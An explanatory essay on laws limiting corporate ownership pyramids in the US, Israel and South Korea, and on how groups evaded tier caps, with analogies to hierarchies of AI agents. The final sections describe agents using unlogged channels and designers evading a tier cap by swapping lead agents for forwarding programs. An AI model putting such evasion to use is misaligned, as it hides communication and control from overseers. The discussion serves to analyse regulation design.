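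This gives the family a reason to move money out of the lower companies. If B pays 100 shekels too much to a firm that the family owns outright, the family gains 100 and bears only 26 of the loss. In *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law*, a review for Israel's parliament, Botosh (2020) calls such transfers tunnelling and counts them among the main dangers of pyramids.

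The three countries drew the graph differently and set different limits.

| | United States (1935) | Israel (2013) | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | A gas or electricity utility, or any company that holds one | A company with publicly traded shares or bonds | A company in a large business group |
| Link | 10% of the votes, or a controlling influence | Control | A shareholding |
| Limit | Two holding companies above a utility | Two tiers of public companies | No new circles of shareholdings; two levels below a holding company, or three if the last is wholly owned |
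| Time to comply | Orders from 1938 onwards | Three tiers by December 2017, two by December 2019 | Existing circles could stay |

### The American utilities

The U.S. *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* applied to electricity and gas groups. The Supreme Court later quoted a finding that the pyramid was "perhaps the most serious defect" of the holding-company system. In the U.S. Code, the 10 per cent threshold covered votes a company held "directly or indirectly", so an owner couldn't break a link just by placing another company in between.

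In *The Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, an address to the American Bar Association, Burns (1938) counted both the elimination of intermediate holding companies and the redistribution of voting power as simplification. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld orders to dissolve two intermediate companies in the Electric Bond and Share group.

It is hard to tell how much the tier limit achieved by itself, because the Act also restricted where a group could operate and what else it could own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, these rules left only a small subset of companies able to own a utility. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

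### Israel's tier count

Israel's law more closely resembles a cap on a hierarchy score. In 2010, 24 business groups controlled 136 of the 596 companies listed on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange. One group had seven layers, and the OECD reports that 58 per cent of groups had at least three.

Botosh cites the Israel Securities Authority's count that in September 2010, 69 companies were in positions the law would later forbid. Seven more joined them over the following years. By the end of 2018, 68 companies had lost a tier and eight still had to. A year later, only one group was in dispute.

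The cap worked almost perfectly if judged by the number of tiers, but only 11 of the 68 companies gave the law as their reason, while 31 cited financial difficulties and 20 cited business strategy. These figures understate the law's effect somewhat, because the count starts three years before the law passed. The stock exchange recorded 29 changes after December 2013, and companies gave the law as at least one reason for 14 of them. An owner who expects a ban may also describe an early sale as strategy. The law also prevents new pyramids, which a count of dismantled ones leaves out.

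### Ways to lose a tier

A company can stop counting towards the cap on tiers without anyone losing control of it. The table uses a chain of three public companies, A, B and C, in which the family owns 51 per cent of A and each company owns 51 per cent of the next.

| Change | Public tiers | Who controls C | Family's share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The family | 13% |
| A buys the rest of B and takes it off the exchange | 2 | The family | 26% |
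| The family buys the rest of A and takes it off the exchange | 2 | The family | 26% |
| B cuts its stake in C to 35% | 2 or 3 | Depends on the other shareholders | 9% |
| B sells its whole stake in C to an outsider | 2 | The outsider | 0% |

In the buyouts in the second and third rows, the family has to pay for the extra shares, and its stake in C doubles, so it bears more of the loss if it takes money out of C. A lawmaker who wants to protect small investors can count that as progress, but the buyouts don't change who directs C.

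Some Israeli companies left the count in this way. Botosh lists Koor Industries and Ispro, both from the IDB group, among the companies that left their pyramids. The *2021 Annual Report* of Discount Investment Corporation, a holding company that belonged to the same group, describes Koor as a wholly owned subsidiary. It also shows that Discount Investment controlled Ispro, which had supposedly left the pyramid to comply with the law, until 2021.

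IDB planned a similar change at the top of its own chain. It had one tier too many for the 2017 deadline, so it planned to sell Discount Investment to a private company that belonged to the same owner, Eduardo Elsztain. *Shaked to let IDB exploit Concentration Law loophole*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that IDB was going to sell bonds to the public and lend the proceeds to the buyer. Elsztain would therefore have paid with bondholders' money, unlike the family in the table. Opponents said the sale would leave in place the structure that the law was meant to prevent.

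### The dispute over Gav-Yam

The group still had three public tiers, one more than the law would allow after the 2019 deadline. Discount Investment controlled Property & Building, which owned 51.7 per cent of Gav-Yam, a property company also known as Bayside. Globes reported that Discount Investment, which held 68.83 per cent of Property & Building, offered to buy the rest and delist the company. Property & Building stayed listed, however, and cut its stake in Gav-Yam to 34.9 per cent. In September 2019 it announced that it no longer controlled Gav-Yam.

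Whether that was true depended on the other shareholders. If only half of the other shares vote, a 34.9 per cent stake provides 51.7 per cent of the votes cast, the same percentage Property & Building owned before it sold any shares. Two campaign groups told the Justice Ministry that no other shareholder had a comparable stake and that Elsztain controlled Gav-Yam's board. The ministry opened an examination because Property & Building had three of the seven directors, according to Globes' *Property & Building sells further 5% of Bayside*. In May 2020 the company reduced its stake again, to just under 30 per cent, which would give it a majority only if fewer than about 43 per cent of the other shares voted.

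A stake of similar size caused less trouble at the supermarket chain Shufersal. Discount Investment cut its share from 50.1 to 33.6 per cent, and Globes' *Elsztain sells 16.5% Shufersal stake* reported that the chain no longer had a controlling shareholder.

Property & Building's control of Gav-Yam turned out to be insecure. Aaron Frenkel, an investor, built up a stake of about 35 per cent and competed for control (Globes, *Aaron Frenkel sells Bayside stake to Property & Building*, 2021). He then agreed to sell his shares to Property & Building, which ended up with 87 per cent, according to Israel National News. Property & Building had given up its majority for about two and a half years.

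The purchase restored the old chain of ownership from Discount Investment through Property & Building to Gav-Yam. A change in Discount Investment's own ownership made this possible. Elsztain had lost the company in a receivership, and Globes' *Elsztain loses Supreme Court Discount Investment sale appeal* reports that the courts approved the sale of an 82 per cent stake to a group of investors. The two largest holders ended up with 29.9 and 29.8 per cent. Discount Investment Corporation explains that because nobody now controls it, it no longer counts as a first-tier company, and the law no longer stops its subsidiaries from controlling other public companies.

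This is defensible, because the law targeted an owner who controls many companies with little capital, and no such owner was left. But the companies below Discount Investment had the same chain above them as before. If the two largest holders agreed to vote together, they would hold 59.7 per cent, and Discount Investment could again count as the first tier. The legal number of tiers can therefore depend on an agreement that doesn't appear in a share register.

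Elsztain's loss of Discount Investment, the clearest loss of control in this group, resulted from the receivership rather than the cap. Other losses were brief. In December 2019 Property & Building announced that the fruit company Mehadrin no longer had a controlling shareholder. Discount Investment again accounted for Mehadrin as a controlled company from 9 March 2020, less than three months later.

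### South Korea's circles

Owners can also keep control with a circle of companies. Suppose A owns 51 per cent of B, B owns 51 per cent of C, and C owns 41 per cent of A. A family with only 10 per cent of A can control 51 per cent of A's votes, because it also decides how C votes. The circle strengthens the family's control, but a graph of the three companies has a global reaching centrality of 0, as it does when every worker reports back to the director.

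South Korea banned new circular shareholdings in July 2014 and required large groups to disclose existing ones. The table combines OECD figures for 2017 and 2019 with later counts by the Korea Fair Trade Commission, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Group Control with 3.5% Ownership by Family Heads* and *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership in Publicly Disclosed Business*.

| Date | Circles | Groups with circles |
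|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 282 | 10 |
| July 2019 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,435 | 5 |

The jump in 2025 comes from one group, Sajo, which had 1,426 circles and had just joined the list of groups that must disclose them. The other four groups had nine between them. A reader who saw only the totals would think the ban had stopped working.

A count of circles also exaggerates change because one shareholding can complete many circles. Suppose A owns shares in ten companies, each of those owns shares in the same ten others, each of those ten others owns shares in B, and B owns shares in A. There are then 100 circles, and B can remove all of them by selling its stake in A. The fall from 282 to 11 may therefore have required far fewer than 271 sales. Asia Business Daily's *Lotte, HD Hyundai, Hanjin, Hyosung... Seven of the Top 30 Groups* lists Lotte's 417 circles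 in July 2014 beside Samsung's 14, but these counts don't show that Lotte's owners had thirty times as much control as Samsung's.

As the circles disappeared, pyramids became more common. The OECD attributes this to government policy, which encouraged groups to reorganise under holding companies. By September 2025, 45 of 92 large groups had done so, up from 8 in 2016, according to Asia Business Daily (2025). The policy made groups more transparent, as the government wanted, because a chain of ownership is easier to follow than many circles. This didn't require the families to give up control, and in 2024, when only twelve circles remained, family heads still controlled their groups with about 3.5 per cent ownership.

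The commission also found 32 cases in which holding companies had invested in Korean affiliates through affiliates abroad, which are outside the ownership graph. Asia Business Daily describes this as a way around the rules.

### Tests of actual control

Owners can easily change the form of a group, so legal limits often also depend on who is really in charge. The American Act covered anyone with a controlling influence over a utility's management, alone or through an arrangement with others. It also treated an organised group of persons as a company, so several people who acted together could count as one node.

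Accountants use a similar test when they decide which companies belong in a group's accounts. Discount Investment Corporation lists the evidence it considers:

- its own stake, including shares it has a right to acquire
- its right to appoint directors
- agreements with other shareholders
- how the remaining shares are distributed, and how their owners vote at meetings
- its ability to set the other company's financial and operating policy

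Israel's bank regulator limits how much a bank may lend to any one group of borrowers, and over time it widened the definition of a group to include all borrowers with significant connections. Without the wider definition, a group could borrow more by splitting into separate companies, much as an owner on Moltbook could register many agents.

Regulators can also negotiate terms that go further than the statute. When a group controlled by Idan Ofer wanted more licences to generate electricity, an Israeli government committee asked it to sell its media holdings first. The group also promised to stay out of Israeli media for 25 years, including news websites, which the law doesn't count as media. South Korea has tried to define evasion in advance. Its Fair Trade Commission published a notice in April 2025 on the types of circumvention by business groups and the criteria for recognising them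 (OECD, 2025).

These tests are harder to apply than a share count, because reasonable people can disagree about influence, while anyone can check whether a stake is above 10 per cent. Eight months after Property & Building said it had given up control of Gav-Yam, the Justice Ministry still hadn't decided whether to go to court. A company that wants to obey the law also needs to know beforehand what the law allows. The rules therefore keep a share count and add a test of control.

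A test of control can also miss influence that has moved to someone new. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, held 15.3 per cent of the Israeli market in 2013 and 22.7 per cent in 2019. Botosh suggests that regulators now need to look at how these investors vote.

### Share registers and message logs

Ownership is much easier to monitor than messages between agents. Public companies have to report large shareholdings, and a false report can lead to penalties. An agent may use an unlogged channel, which it has no legal duty to disclose.

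Ownership also changes slowly. Israeli groups had six years to get down to two tiers, and each sale left a dated record. Agents can switch whom they take instructions from many times an hour. Selling shares can also be expensive. Property & Building expected to report a loss of 32 million shekels on its sale in May 2020. Adding a relay or a few hundred messages costs very little, so designers may respond to a cap faster and more often than these owners did.

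Control also means something different in companies than in agent networks. A majority shareholder has a legal right to outvote everyone else, even if it never does so. Agents usually have no such right over one another, and an agent whose instructions the others ignore has no effective control, whatever its title.

The sample is also small. Botosh describes Israel's law as the only one of its kind today, and it took effect amid debt restructurings and other reforms. The three cases show how owners can respond to a cap, but not how often designers of agent systems would do the same.

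A cap on agents would have the same weakness if it only counted tiers. Suppose a rule allows two tiers of registered agents, and the thirteen-agent tree has to comply. A designer could replace the three leads with ordinary programs that forward the director's orders. The director and the nine workers would then form two tiers, and the director would still control all nine. The tree would also comply if the leads stopped taking orders from the director, because the leads and their workers would form two tiers, but the director would then control nobody.
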